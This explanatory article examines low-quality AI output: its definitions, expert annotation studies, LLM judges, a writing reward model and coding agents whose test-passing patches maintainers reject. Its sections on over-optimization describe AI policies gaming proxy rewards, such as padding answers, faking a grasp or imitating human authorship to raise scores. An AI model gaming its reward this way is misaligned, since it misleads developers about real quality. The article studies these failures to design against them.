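# Designing AI systems to produce less low-quality content: grounding, multi-dimensional evaluation and resistance to metric gaming

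## Low-quality AI output and four ways to design against it

"Slop" is the everyday word for poor-quality text, images, audio and video made with generative AI. The word meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste in the 1800s, and later rubbish in general. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) defines it as "digital content of low quality" that people usually produce in quantity with AI. Macquarie Dictionary's *Word of the Year 2025 Shortlist* (2025) adds that the content often contains errors and that the user did not request it.

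"Low quality" leaves a good deal open, since a garbled paragraph and a polished, empty one fail a reader in different ways. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that any strict definition will separate slop from everything else. They propose a family resemblance instead, meaning a set of features that typical cases tend to have in common:

- *Superficial competence*: the output shows a skill that would take real expertise to achieve without AI, but has little substance, craft or intent to communicate underneath. A work memo with perfect grammar and no point is an example.
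- *Asymmetric effort*: a short prompt replaces nearly all the work that the same output would once have required.
- *Mass producibility*: the output belongs to a digital system that can generate and spread such material on a huge scale.

Superficial competence is a property of the output, while the other two features concern how someone made it and where it went. Definitions differ over these two. Simon Willison, a software developer who helped popularise the word, puts the fault in the act of sharing. In *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, Willison (2024) calls content slop when someone generates it mindlessly and thrusts it on people who did not ask for it. His example is an AI-generated Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank among the city's attractions. By this definition, the same paragraph can be slop in a colleague's inbox and useful to the person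 who requested and checked it. Willison (2026) later quoted a social media post describing slop as something that takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce. The literature review *AI Slop* sorts the existing definitions into content-centred and practice-centred ones and finds the disagreement unresolved.

When ordinary users say "AI slop", they seem to mean both that the content is defective and that they see too much of it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) analysed 516 posts and comments containing the phrase from six Reddit forums. Defects in the content were the largest theme, with 305 instances, and 110 were complaints that platforms keep pushing it into people's feeds. A smaller group (35) objected to the content being machine-made, sometimes regardless of its visible quality. One researcher did the initial coding, and the forums dealt mostly with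 video and images, so the proportions may not carry over to text.

Designers of AI models control the content but have very little control over its distribution. For design purposes, slop is therefore most usefully defined as output that looks finished but lacks substance, accuracy or relevance. Identifying such output still takes judgment. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, found that yes-or-no verdicts on slop were somewhat subjective, although they were related to qualities such as coherence and relevance. *Science or Slop?* (2026) measures superficial competence in the narrow domain of scientific papers, for instance by counting the sections that no other section refers to.

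Not everyone agrees that slop needs fixing. Kommers and colleagues point out that the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell's pictures as kitsch in 1939, and Rockwell now has a museum. Mantzarlis (2025), in *A tentative taxonomy of AI slop*, adds that most slop is not misinformation, because it typically does not present itself as genuine. Both points apply better to entertainment, such as talking cats, than to a software patch or a medical answer, where the reader wants something specific and may not notice if it is missing.

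### How training can produce fluent, empty text

The first stage of building a language model is *pretraining*, in which developers tune a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. This makes the model good at continuing text plausibly, but it doesn't check whether the continuation is true, so an invented reference in the right format can look nearly as good as a real one. *AI Slop*, drawing on Peterson (2025), adds that models generate towards the centre of the distribution they learned, which favours common patterns over rare, specialised knowledge. The review calls this structural and doesn't expect better training to cure it. That seems too strong, since later stages of training do change what a model writes, but a pull towards the generic is to be expected in a system trained on prediction.

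Next, developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers that people have written. The model learns the form of a good answer from these, including its tone and layout, and can reproduce that form on subjects where it lacks knowledge.

The next stage is training on preferences or scores. In the classic version, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which outputs people will prefer and gives each output a score. That score is a *proxy metric*, a measurable substitute for the quality people want. Errors can enter before any optimization begins, because a labeller may choose an answer that only appears to do what was wanted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look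 as though it was grasping a ball. The written equivalent would be a confident, well-organised answer whose facts the labeller had no time to check.

### Reinforcement learning and its scores

Developers use the score to train the model with *reinforcement learning* (RL). The model generates outputs, each output is scored, and the training algorithm adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*.

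*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a widely used RL method, for mathematical problems. An older method, PPO, trains an additional network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. GRPO drops that network and instead compares several answers to the same question.

Suppose the question is how long to boil an egg. The policy writes four answers, and the reward model gives them 3, 5, 5 and 7. The average is 5 and the standard deviation about 1.41. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation:

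advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The results are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the fourth answer more likely and the first less likely, while the two middle answers have no direct effect. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, because only differences within the group count. This is why developers often run GRPO with many samples per prompt, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. GRPO helped raise a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems.

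The comparison is only as reliable as the scores. If the 7 went to an answer that gave a wrong cooking time after three paragraphs of egg chemistry, GRPO would reinforce the whole answer, including the padding and the error.

A score can come from an *LLM judge* instead of a reward model. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade an output or choose between two. A model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons its answers win. A judge may work from a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria often written for one prompt. A judge that checks the criteria one at a time is called a *verifier*. The grades are proxy metrics whether developers use them to evaluate a finished model or, as in rubric-based RL, to train one.

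### Over-optimization

Optimizing a proxy for quality usually improves true quality at first. With further optimization, true quality levels off and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising, which researchers call *over-optimization*. A closely related term, *reward hacking* or metric gaming, means raising the training score without improving the quality it stands for, or while harming it. Both are instances of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

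Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, produced the standard measurement of this effect. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters as the ground truth instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

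They applied the pressure in two ways. One was RL. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy selects its favourite. To measure how far optimization had moved the policy from its starting point they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took its square root, *d*. The gold score *R* followed two simple curves:

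- best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- RL: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it then declines. Under the best-of-*n* formula, the score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the entire gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still predicted the results when they later ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000.

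Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization pressure, and more preference data generally helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy performed better at the start and gained less from optimization, but it did not over-optimize noticeably more. The experiment compared only two policy sizes.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn in the curve mainly to the policy drifting into kinds of output that were absent from the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in that data, so the reward model learned to favour length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where that helps. They had seen very long answers of this sort in their other experiments. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the downturn alone. If a proxy equals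 true quality plus well-behaved noise, selecting on it favours some outputs only because the noise raised their scores, but true quality still rises.

Later work has kept the general picture and refined it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. The RL formula also fitted these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 replacing the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. They report that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once *K* exceeds roughly log *M*, further optimization has no more information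 about preferences to draw on. Taken at face value, the formula also implies that squaring the number of comparisons raises the maximum gain by only about 41%.

All three studies use a model to represent true quality, so their plots show a weak proxy diverging from a stronger one. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since the setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually intend.

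### Four design options

*Grounding* ties what a system writes to checkable evidence outside the model, such as retrieved documents or experiment records. The system can consult sources as it writes, and a person or program can then compare the draft with the evidence and correct anything unsupported. Grounding helps most with accuracy, but an answer with a sound source for every sentence can still fail to answer the question.

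Developers can score quality on several dimensions during evaluation, and can also use those scores as rewards in training. If a proxy for quality omits a relevant feature, a model optimized for that proxy can get worse on the feature without lowering its score. Separate scores for features such as accuracy, relevance and concision leave fewer of them unmeasured. However, each new score is also a proxy, and someone still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against concision.

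In *adversarial testing*, people or programs try to make a system or its grader fail. For example, a tester might add confident filler to a wrong answer and see whether its score goes up. This is also a form of evaluation, and it is most useful before a training run depends on the grader, because RL will search for the same weaknesses with far more attempts. It can miss exploits that the testers do not think to try.

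Developers can also change training itself, so that the policy cannot easily raise its score without improving its work. One common method, included in GRPO, is to penalize KL divergence from the starting model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty did no more than early stopping would have, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Another method is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, as *DeepSeekMath* did in one variant. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the optimization into *k* rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would add β*d* log *k* to the final gold score, under the simplifying assumption that the coefficients stay the same from round to round. Patching a single known exploit looks less promising. In the 2024 study of direct methods, correcting for answer length did not reduce over-optimization and may have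 made it worse.

### The objection from incentives

These options assume that somebody wants to remove bad output, but many publishers of slop don't. Willison, in *41 posts tagged “slop”*, summarises Jason Koebler's reporting on the AI images that flooded Facebook. Most seemed to come from individuals in countries such as India and the Philippines who wanted payments from Facebook's creator bonus programme. Li and Banks describe a similar arrangement at TikTok, whose rewards programme requires 100,000 views in the past 30 days. They also describe a crudely made AI video about a jilted ginger cat, whose rival has an oddly rendered third leg. It drew 186.5 million views, so the creator of such a video has little reason to pay for better work.

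Kommers and colleagues give an economic explanation for low-quality AI content. They argue that people would consume a vast range of very specific content, but most of it has too small an audience to cover the cost of making it. AI brings that cost close to zero, so the content no longer has to be good to be worth making. They extend the argument to employees who produce reports nobody believes in and scientists who publish a string of minor advances.

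If this account is right, better models will not reduce the volume of slop and could increase it, because they make competent-looking material even easier to produce. Better design also does not change what platforms pay for and recommend, and it would not satisfy the Reddit users who reject AI content because AI made it.

Better design can help people who want good work but cannot easily tell whether they have it, such as a programmer reviewing a patch or a patient reading about a drug. It can also improve what a careless publisher gets by default. A relevance check might have kept the food bank out of the travel guide even though nobody reviewed the text. Checkable sources also reduce the effort required of readers, which lessens the imbalance described in some practice-centred definitions. Neither Kommers and colleagues nor Li and Banks estimate how much slop comes from indifferent publishers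 and how much from disappointed users, so it is unclear how much of the problem design can solve.

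## What experts call slop, and whether machines can score it

Before developers can score quality on several dimensions, they have to choose the dimensions. Shaib and colleagues asked 19 people to define slop and list its characteristics. Six worked in natural language processing, five in writing, and the others in machine learning, engineering, linguistics and philosophy. Eight had never encountered the word in connection with AI, so their definitions probably describe what they dislike in AI text more than how people use the term.

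### From 19 definitions to seven codes

The researchers reduced the answers to a list of recurring complaints, or codes, and combined any that overlapped. For example, they merged vagueness into information density. Five professional copy-editors then tried out the codes on ten news articles and ten short answers, and met to agree on what the terms meant. The result was seven codes under three themes. The examples come from Shaib and colleagues' guidance.

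| Theme | Code | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words, little information | A 33-word sentence that opens "In today's fast-paced modern world" and contains nothing specific |
| Information utility | Relevance | Content that does not address the question or task | A list of the health benefits of running, in reply to someone who wants a faster marathon time |
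| Information quality | Factuality | False, invented or misleading claims | A groundbreaking study by a Harvard researcher who does not exist |
| Information quality | Bias | One-sided claims, or no point of view where the reader needs one | A statement that a year's economic policy changes were "universally beneficial" |
| Style quality | Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | Three sentences in a row that each report the success of the same project |
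| Style quality | Coherence | Sentences or paragraphs that do not follow from one another | Climate change, polar bears and melting ice cream in consecutive sentences |
| Style quality | Tone | Wording that is unnatural, bloated, too complex or wrong for the setting | "The earthen area that formerly held the puddle was now dry" |

Real cases are less blatant. In one article, every editor marked a digression about Roman physicians and injured gladiators as irrelevant.

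Relevance came up most often, but in only nine of the 19 definitions. Factuality and repetition came up in seven each, and bias in two. Bias is an awkward category because it covers both too much opinion and too little, so training a model to hedge every claim might correct an excess of opinion but leave the model with too little.

### What the copy-editors agreed on

Three of the copy-editors, each with 15 to 30 years' experience, did the main annotation. The news articles came in three versions, a human-written original, an AI-written counterpart, and an AI version written with instructions to avoid the obvious signs of machine writing. The question-answering texts were AI answers to real Bing queries from the MS MARCO dataset. Articles averaged 871 words and answers 55. For each text, an editor first decided whether it was slop as a whole, then highlighted the faulty stretches, or *spans*,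 and labelled each span with one or more codes. All three editors annotated the same 45 articles and ten answers so that their judgments could be compared.

The researchers compared highlights using *span precision*, the share of one editor's highlighted text that another editor also highlighted. If the first editor marks 100 words and the second marks 80 of those words, the precision is 0.80.

To compare verdicts on whole texts, they used Cohen's kappa (κ), which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

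κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two editors each call 34 out of 100 articles slop, the average rate in the study, and give the same verdict on 58. If each had picked 34 articles at random, they would agree on about 55 on average, so kappa is only 0.06. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

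| Pair of editors | Span precision (articles) | Cohen's κ | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The two editors whose highlights overlapped most agreed on the overall verdict less often than chance would predict.

Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa can seem too low when one verdict is uncommon, so they also report Gwet's AC1. It has the same form but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "slop" verdicts. In the example above, this lowers chance agreement to 45% and raises the score from 0.06 to 0.24. The correction helps, but a verdict that editors give a third of the time is not rare, and values between 0.12 and 0.42 are still poor for a label that might decide what a model learns.

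The span figures also somewhat overstate agreement. They don't take the codes into account, so two editors count as agreeing when one objects to a sentence's tone and the other to its accuracy. A paragraph that neither editor marked scores a perfect 1.0, which raises the average for any article with many such paragraphs.

The two results are compatible. Highlighting only requires an editor to decide whether a passage is bad, while the verdict also requires deciding how many bad passages, and of what kind, make the whole text slop. Two editors can therefore mark the same passage and disagree about the article. The guide explicitly allowed a text to contain slop without being slop overall. Editor 3 highlighted an average of 12.6 spans per article, and editor 2 only 3.7. Their priorities differed too. In the news articles, density, relevance, factuality and bias all predicted editor 1's verdicts,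 only density predicted editor 2's, and no code reliably predicted editor 3's.

The editors' agreement on individual codes, measured by AC1, was highest for factuality (0.76), bias (0.67) and structure (0.51), and lowest for relevance (0.22) and tone (0.20). Relevance was the experts' most common complaint, yet the editors seldom agreed on whether a text had that fault. When collecting training data, asking about specific faults looks safer than asking "is this slop?", but labels for some of the faults people care about most will still be noisy.

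### Which faults predicted the verdict

Texts with more highlighted spans tended to be labeled slop, with a correlation of 0.70 for news and 0.51 for question answering. The researchers then used logistic regression, which relates several features to a yes-or-no outcome, to see which codes predicted the label. All seven were significant in the combined data, with relevance slightly ahead of density and tone.

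The pattern changed when the two kinds of text were analyzed separately. In news, the significant predictors of the editors' verdicts were coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias. In question answering, the strongest predictors were factuality and structure. Shaib and colleagues suggest the answers may have been too short for padding or tone to matter much. The same editors gave the verdicts and coded the text, so the regression shows which codes were associated with their verdicts but cannot show that fixing a fault would have changed them.

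Factuality is missing from the list for news. Editors spent 10 to 15 minutes on each article, which left little time to check claims, and a fluent false statement may not feel like slop. A news-writing system tuned to avoid what these editors call slop could therefore become better organised without becoming more accurate.

### Automatic scores for slop

Some codes have conventional metrics. For example, compression can detect repetition, and readability formulas estimate vocabulary complexity. But three of the five codes that were significant in news had no reliable automatic measure.

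Shaib and colleagues nevertheless trained simple classifiers on the features they could compute. They measured each classifier's performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen slop text gets a higher slop score than a randomly chosen non-slop text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Syntactic features alone, such as the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure or the number of noun phrases, did best, scoring 0.64 (±0.06) with one type of classifier and 0.68 (±0.09) with another. A different set of features did best on news alone, so the success of syntax may not carry over to other texts.

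They also gave the editors' guide to three language models and asked for verdicts. *Precision* is the share of a model's slop verdicts that matched the human label, and *recall* is the share of human-labelled slop that the model found.

| Judge | κ with human labels | Precision | Recall | Texts called slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 3% |
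| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 7% |

People called about 34% of the texts slop, so a judge that flagged texts at random would have a precision of about 0.34. GPT-5's precision was barely higher, and DeepSeek-V3's was lower. The models' low kappas are less damning than they look, because two of the three pairs of human editors scored no higher than 0.06, and a fourth copy-editor might also have scored near zero. The models differed more clearly from the editors in how lenient they were. They passed more than 90% of the texts, so as training rewards they would rarely have penalized anything.

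The models also did badly at finding the bad passages, although the editors did agree with one another on this task. GPT-5's highlights had a character-level precision of 0.14 and recall of 0.11, and giving it five worked examples did not help. Qwen-7B, a much smaller model, reached 0.32 and 0.30 after fine-tuning on annotated text.

In another test, GPT-5 searched the news articles for one code at a time. It marked 374 spans, compared with the editors' 135, but on average covered only 3% of the text the editors had marked. It found at least one fault in 80% of the articles, and the editors did in 82%. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the model largely agreed with people about which articles contained slop. The reported precision of 0.81 and recall of 0.83 don't support this, because flagging 80% of the articles at random would give nearly the same numbers.

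All three judges are now old models, and newer ones may do better. An alternative is to count specific features of the text instead of asking for an overall verdict. *SlopBench* (2026) measures length, repeated openings, paragraph rhythm and a fixed list of stock constructions, and takes its norms for the last two from human writing that predates ChatGPT. *Science or Slop?* found that its own counts for scientific papers also correlated with reviewers' ratings. Such counts are repeatable and easy to inspect, but an answer with varied openings and no stock phrases can still be irrelevant or wrong.

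### A reward model built from professional edits

Comparing two versions of a paragraph is easier than deciding whether a text is slop. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used corrections by professional writers to train a reward model to make such comparisons. Chakrabarty also co-wrote the slop study, so the two projects share some ideas.

The corrections come from the LAMP corpus, which Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) introduced in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* They took paragraphs from respected publications, derived from each an instruction that could have produced it, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B write to those instructions. Eighteen professional writers then made 8,035 edits, sorted into seven categories such as clichés and unnecessary exposition. None of the three models wrote better than the others.

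In one example, a father and daughter visit a Japanese restaurant where "the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks". The writer deleted the chopsticks and added that this was their father-daughter dinner, a habit since the mother died two years earlier.

Editing produces preference data without asking anyone to compare two answers, because the edited version counts as better than the original. In ordinary preference collection, a labeller may have to choose between two poor answers that differ in a dozen ways, and the choice shows little about what was wrong with either. Edited pairs differ only where a professional saw something to fix. The corpus also contains quality scores from 1 to 10 for each paragraph before and after editing. The score for one account of waiting in a car during a storm rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

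The 2024 paper reports 1,057 paragraphs and the 2025 paper 1,282 pairs, of which Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,000 for training. They trained the reward model both to choose the better of two paragraphs and to predict the score of a single one. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the model could not learn to favour whichever paragraph came first. Across both tasks, this made 4,000 training examples. The most accurate version, the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM), adapts ModernBERT-Large, a network that processes text but does not generate it. It was more accurate than versions built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

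The test used 4,729 pairs of texts from five datasets. Each figure below is the percentage of pairs in which a system preferred the text labelled as better, so guessing gives 50%. Pangram is a commercial detector of AI-generated text, and o3 and GPT-4o are general language models used with a prompt.

| Dataset and what it compares | Pairs | WQRM | o3 | Pangram | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
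| Synthetic Mirror: award-winning authors and AI imitations | 1,120 | 99.8 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 7.5 |
| Art or Artifice: *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | 144 | 80.6 | 85.4 | 72.6 | 56.2 |
| LAMP test set: AI drafts and edited versions | 1,206 | 72.6 | 41.4 | 56.5 | 37.8 |
| Style Mimic: award-winning authors and student imitations | 300 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.3 | 47.7 |
| LM Arena: AI answers, judged by the public | 1,959 | 51.0 | 59.6 | 48.4 | 55.4 |
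| Mean of the five | | 74.3 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 40.9 |

GPT-4o chose the AI imitation over the published author's writing more than 92% of the time. Using it as the judge in a training run would reward the model being trained for moving away from good prose.

WQRM's mean of 74.3% is raised by its result on Synthetic Mirror, a test that a system can pass by spotting machine-written text without judging quality, as Pangram's perfect score shows. Without that dataset, WQRM's mean falls to 67.9% and its lead over o3 shrinks from 10 points to about 4. The remaining lead comes from the LAMP test set, which contains the same sort of edited paragraph as the training data. On Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts, WQRM and o3 are level. The labels in Style Mimic also rest on an assumption, since the dataset always counts the famous author as better than the student.

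WQRM performs at chance on LM Arena. The researchers attribute this to noisy crowd judgments, which is plausible because no system did well there. But LM Arena makes up about two-fifths of the benchmark and is the part closest to what ordinary users request. If every comparison counted equally, WQRM's accuracy would be 70%.

### Choosing among drafts

Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested the reward model on editing. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to edit in steps, listing weak passages, rewriting each one and substituting the new wording. For each of 100 first drafts in fiction, non-fiction and product marketing, the editing model wrote 20 revisions. WQRM scored them, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers, who didn't know the scores, then ranked the first draft, a randomly chosen revision and the highest-scoring revision. Three writers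 judged each set.

The top-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. Most of the improvement came from selecting revisions by score, since editing alone improved the average rank only slightly. The preference held in all three domains and was strongest in fiction, which dominates the training data.

Larger score differences predicted the experts' preferences more reliably. The experts preferred the text WQRM scored higher 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point. An individual expert was 55% likely to prefer the higher-scored text when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% likely when it was above three points. A developer could reasonably act only on large differences.

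Picking the best of 20 is also gentle optimization, and more pressure could lead to over-optimization, as it did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not train a writing model against WQRM with RL, so we can't tell from their study how soon that would happen with WQRM.

Accuracy is the quality most likely to be neglected. The restaurant edit improved the paragraph by adding a backstory that was not in the draft. Similarly, an automatic revision of a memoir about a writer's father added that he had said little about the writing before. Invented detail is normal in fiction but a serious fault in a product description or a news report. WQRM rewards specific detail but cannot check whether it is true, and the nine writers ranked overall quality without scoring accuracy separately.

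A further experiment suggests that some of what looks like bad style comes from a lack of content. The researchers retrained WQRM with 180 paragraphs by human writers, then scored several language models on short prompts and on prompts that supplied detailed content. With short prompts, the models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. With detailed content, the best reached about 7.0, while creative-writing students working from the same material had a median of 8.6. Part of the gap between people and models comes from the retraining data, in which the researchers had assigned a 10 to every added paragraph by an award-winning author and a 7.5 to every one by a student. Those assigned scores less easily explain why the models improved when given detailed content.

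### How far the two results conflict

Shaib and colleagues ran WQRM on their own annotated texts. Its scores correlated only weakly with the yes-or-no slop label, at 0.25 for news and 0.15 for question answering. The scores also tended to fall as the number of highlighted faults rose. This correlation was stronger than the one with the label in news (0.48), but only slightly stronger in question answering (0.19).

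This is roughly what one would expect from the training data. When Shaib and colleagues matched LAMP's edit categories to their own codes, none corresponded to factuality or bias, yet factuality was among the strongest predictors of slop in question answering. When WQRM scores a single text, it reads only that text, so its score cannot reflect whether an answer addresses the question. It was also trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, whereas the MS MARCO answers averaged 55.

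So the conflict is smaller than it looks from the headline numbers. WQRM can often pick the better-written version of a paragraph, especially in fiction and when the difference is large, but that doesn't make it a slop detector. Its weak correlation with the overall label may be due as much to disagreement among the editors as to the model. For a question-answering system, WQRM would at most be one of several scores, alongside checks for relevance and accuracy.

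### Later work on writing rewards

Newer studies have tried to remove the shortcuts. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, whose paired texts match in grammatical correctness, factual accuracy and length, so a reward model cannot succeed just by picking the longer one, a known weakness of preference models. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses part of the dataset, describes the labelling. Eleven professional evaluators trained for eight hours and scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair qualified only if at least two of three annotators agreed and the scores differed by at least a point.

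Conventional reward models, which output a score directly, got 52.7% of these pairs right. Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing got 81.8% right. The filtering probably inflates both figures because it removes the cases on which experts disagree.

Adding written reasons to the training inputs also helped in the WQRM experiments, raising one Llama version from 57.6% to 70.2%. The advantage of reasoning is smaller in *UniCreative* (2026), which reports 80.7% agreement for a reward model that reasons about two texts side by side, about 78% for the best conventional ones, and 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between reasoning and conventional models is 3 points on this benchmark and 29 on another, which suggests that conventional models do well when superficial cues happen to favor the better text.

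Scoring is easier when the criteria are more explicit. Whether a story has the requested narrator, for example, is a much more settled question than whether the story is good. The seven-billion-parameter reward model in *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) scores how well a text meets detailed requirements. It reached a correlation score of 94.6, close to the human annotators' 95.7. A larger general model reached 93.6 with only a prompt.

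Other projects collect people's reasons as well as their choices. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), expert screenwriters judged 500 pairs of stories and explained each preference, and *EnGRICH* (2026) trains reward models on human critiques. Researchers have also begun to use WQRM as a measuring tool. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that less predictable writing tends to get slightly higher WQRM scores, with an average correlation of about 0.11 for model-written text. The correlation may reflect a real link between unpredictability and quality, or only a bias in this reward model.

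Professional edits and critiques are expensive. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) avoids new expert labelling by using texts that already have credentials, such as published papers, prize-winning fiction and peer-reviewed encyclopedia articles. It trains a reward model to score them above the output of current AI models. It also reports that off-the-shelf judges, and even model-generated rubrics, underrate expert human writing relative to fluent AI prose, much as GPT-4o did on Synthetic Mirror.

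With this approach, the reward model may learn to recognise human authorship instead of quality. Pangram's perfect score showed that this is possible. A writing model trained against such a reward could raise its score by making its text look human-written. Testing the reward model on pairs of human-written texts would help expose the problem, because the model couldn't pick the better text by detecting AI authorship.

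## Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would reject

The copy-editors in the slop study often disagreed about whether an article was slop. Tests give software a less disputed measure, since a program either passes a test or fails it. Developers can easily run the same tests on thousands of attempts, and they use the results to compare models and as rewards in RL. Test results should therefore be the best candidate for a single automatic score of quality.

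### How a test-based score works

The best-known benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench, draws its tasks from open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In each case, someone reported a problem (an *issue*), a programmer proposed code changes to fix it (a *pull request*), and the project's *maintainers* accepted, or *merged*, the changes.

In SWE-bench Verified, the model gets the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a set of changes, known as a patch. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once a patch fixes the issue. Tests in the second group already passed on the old code, and are run again to check that the patch hasn't broken anything they cover.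 A patch succeeds only if it passes every test, and the model's score is the percentage of problems it solves.

A test runs the code on chosen inputs and checks the output. Documentation and readability don't affect the output, so a tangled, unexplained patch can pass the same tests as a clear one. So can a patch that duplicates a function the project already has. The next programmer then has to untangle the code, and may fix a bug in one copy of the function without knowing about the other.

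### Fifteen patches, none ready to merge

In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, compared a coding agent's test results with a fuller review of the same work. The agent, a program that let the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet read and edit files and run commands, attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. These issues had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed all the human-written tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

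The researchers then reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues, looking for five kinds of fault, and counted a patch as ready to merge only if it had none. None of the 15 patches was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Fault | Patches that passed the tests | Patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 of 4 | 11 of 11 |
| Too few tests of its own | 4 of 4 | 10 of 11 |
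| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 of 4 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 3 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 2 of 4 | 7 of 11 |

One of the passing patches added a function for cutting text without splitting emoji. It passed all 26 tests, but it didn't use the project's existing counting function and added redundant type checks. METR estimated that the passing patches needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original tasks took.

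Four passing patches are a very small sample, and METR's own staff reviewed them. Both projects also have high standards, and METR thinks better prompts or tools could close part of the gap.

### What maintainers accepted

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI-written pull requests. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They covered 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that experts had screened for unfair tests. In the main analysis, METR counted a patch as accepted only if it passed the tests and a maintainer approved it.

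The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. They could not run the usual automatic checks, but they knew the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

Maintainers' decisions are also noisy. When METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise.

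Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for not following the project's standards. Others had more serious faults, either breaking other code or, in the maintainer's view, failing to fix the issue. Code quality did not simply follow test scores. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than the Anthropic models, while the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

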